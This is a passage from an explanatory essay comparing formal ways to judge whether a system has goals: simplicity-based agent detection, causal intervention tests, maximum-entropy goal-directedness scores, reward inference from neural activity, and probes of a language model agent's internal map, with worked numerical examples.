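For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as likely as the device hypothesis, with a probability of 99.9%. The path that changes direction looks like a device or an agent depending on whether the observer considers agents that change their goals. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, but only because the observer has to choose between two poor explanations. A model in which all four moves were equally likely at each of the 100 steps would have scored 138.6, which is better than either.

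Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case between device and agent, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. A go-playing network that does no search is more clearly an agent, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short. By the same reasoning, the chess table would count as an agent just as clearly as the engine does.

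The result also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If the measure ignores running time, a device's program can contain an agent's goal and a planner, so no agent is much simpler than the equivalent device. If it counts running time but leaves out the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents more heavily to compensate. They call their definition of agency relative, and the probability it produces is explicitly the observer's.

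### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

A stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that an observer must consider more than what a system actually does. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The stone doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

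In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start choosing left. In general, the mouse's decision rule D depends on some feature W of the world if

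P(D | do(W = w)) ≠ P(D | do(W = w′))

for some pair of settings w and w′, where "do" means that the experimenter fixes the setting and holds everything else constant.

Further experiments can separate ends from means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, so it might care about its position for its own sake. The experimenter can test this by making the cheese arrive wherever the mouse is, and letting the mouse learn this too. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every objective under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set each relationship in the environment at will. A robot that never discovers that its buttons are the wrong way round would violate the optimality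 assumption.

This definition can separate the engine from the table. If the rules change so that stalemate counts as a win, an engine that takes the rules as an input will choose different moves, but the table will not. The thermostat also fails the test, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They also generally count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces. This seems right for a policy that only reacts, but a frozen network that could read about the new conditions and replan would pass their test.

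### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the procedure gives different answers depending on which parts of a causal model the observer labels as mechanisms. Their alternative gives a score instead of a yes or no. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, and for a given reward it is

the maximum over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions)],

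where the sum covers all the system's decisions. Here π_β is a soft-optimal policy for that reward, and β says how strongly it favours better actions. The score is how much better this policy predicts the system than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The model predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), and the best fit is β = log 2, which gives 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score, which is the improvement over guessing, is 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69. Doubling the reward doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. But a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, with β = −log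 2. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could make such scores negative, but that would be a convention about how to report avoidance.

They tested the measure on a windy grid beside a cliff, using policies that were optimal for goals of different sizes. As the goal grew from one square to four, the score for the designers' reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well by accident. They also searched for the reward over grid squares that best predicted each policy's behaviour. Those scores stayed between 32 and 35, since the policies always headed for the nearest part of the goal and a narrower reward explained that behaviour better. The search can miss good explanations, since with a one-square goal it reached only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the designers' reward.

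If the reward could depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score and the measure would be trivial, which is the log-probability problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining the reward over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up. The claim that a system has a goal can then be false. For example, over an even number of moves, the patrolling robot would score zero for any fixed reward that depends only on the room, because it chooses each room equally often and the model cannot predict which room it will choose on a given move.

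A perfect thermostat with two settings can score at most 0.69 per decision, while a chess player with 30 legal moves can score up to log 30, or about 3.4. Chess can therefore provide more evidence of a goal, but the engine and the table still score the same. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence and suggest examining mechanisms might eventually work better.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a different measure. It uses subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then checks how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The measure helps separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability, but the experimenters supply the goal, so it doesn't reveal a goal that nobody has thought of.

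### Inferring a reward from neural activity

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat the activity inside a network as the behaviour to explain. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, model each neuron as choosing whether to fire. All the neurons share a reward that depends on which of them are firing, minus a cost for making each neuron's firing depend on the others and on any outside input. With no outside input, the inferred reward for a pattern of firing σ is, up to scale and an added constant,

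r(σ) = Σ log[p(σᵢ | the other neurons) / p(σᵢ)],

where σᵢ says whether neuron i is firing. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and match each other 90% of the time. When they match, the reward is 2 × log(0.9/0.5) = 1.18, and when they differ it is 2 × log(0.1/0.5) = −3.22. The method concludes that the pair's function is to match.

Chalk and colleagues tested the approach on eight simulated neurons that they had optimised to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for another. This function was hard to guess from the neurons' activity. The inferred rewards fell into two groups, and the higher reward occurred only when the network fired the right number of spikes. The researchers then used the inferred reward to predict how the network should respond after losing a cell, or when one input became less common. These predictions became more accurate with more data.

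But Chalk and colleagues had built the network to maximise a reward and assumed that it would do so again after each change. The method would also infer a reward for matching from two neurons that merely excite each other. It can't account for every network, however. If one neuron tended to copy the other while the other tended to do the opposite, no shared reward of this kind could explain both. For a real neural circuit, where nobody knows the true reward, Chalk and colleagues propose testing whether the inferred reward predicts responses under new conditions.

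### What internals can settle

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside a model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids of different sizes. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. But when they added a key with no door to open, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, whereas an observer might infer a small reward for keys.

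They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than a different goal, which the moves alone could not have shown. But a wrong map will make some mistaken moves look right by chance, and overall the true map predicted about 87% of the model's moves, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed map.

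The best evidence would come from changing the representation and seeing whether the moves changed to match. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from grids where the model or the goal was in a different position. This affected the model's choices only when they changed every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The model may therefore store a map there without using that copy to choose its moves.

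Without a causal test of this kind, it can be too easy to read goals into internal states as well. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines a machine as an agent if its internal states make sense as beliefs in a decision problem where it cannot see everything. By this definition, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on the world.

The chess engine would easily pass a causal test. If an engineer sets the value of a knight above that of a queen, the engine should start giving up queens to save knights, in positions the engineer can predict. To make the same change to the table, the engineer would have to rewrite its entries one by one. Researchers can use devaluation tests to look for a similar difference from the outside, but a large enough table could contain the right response to every test.

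Examining a system's internals could also distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. The robot that confuses the buttons acts like one that values B, but its stored map would show the mistake. A planner that stores the designer's reward moves exactly like one that stores a shaped version, but an engineer could read which reward each one stores and predict what it would do at a new discount rate. In a trained network, someone would first have to find the part that stores the map or reward, if there is one.
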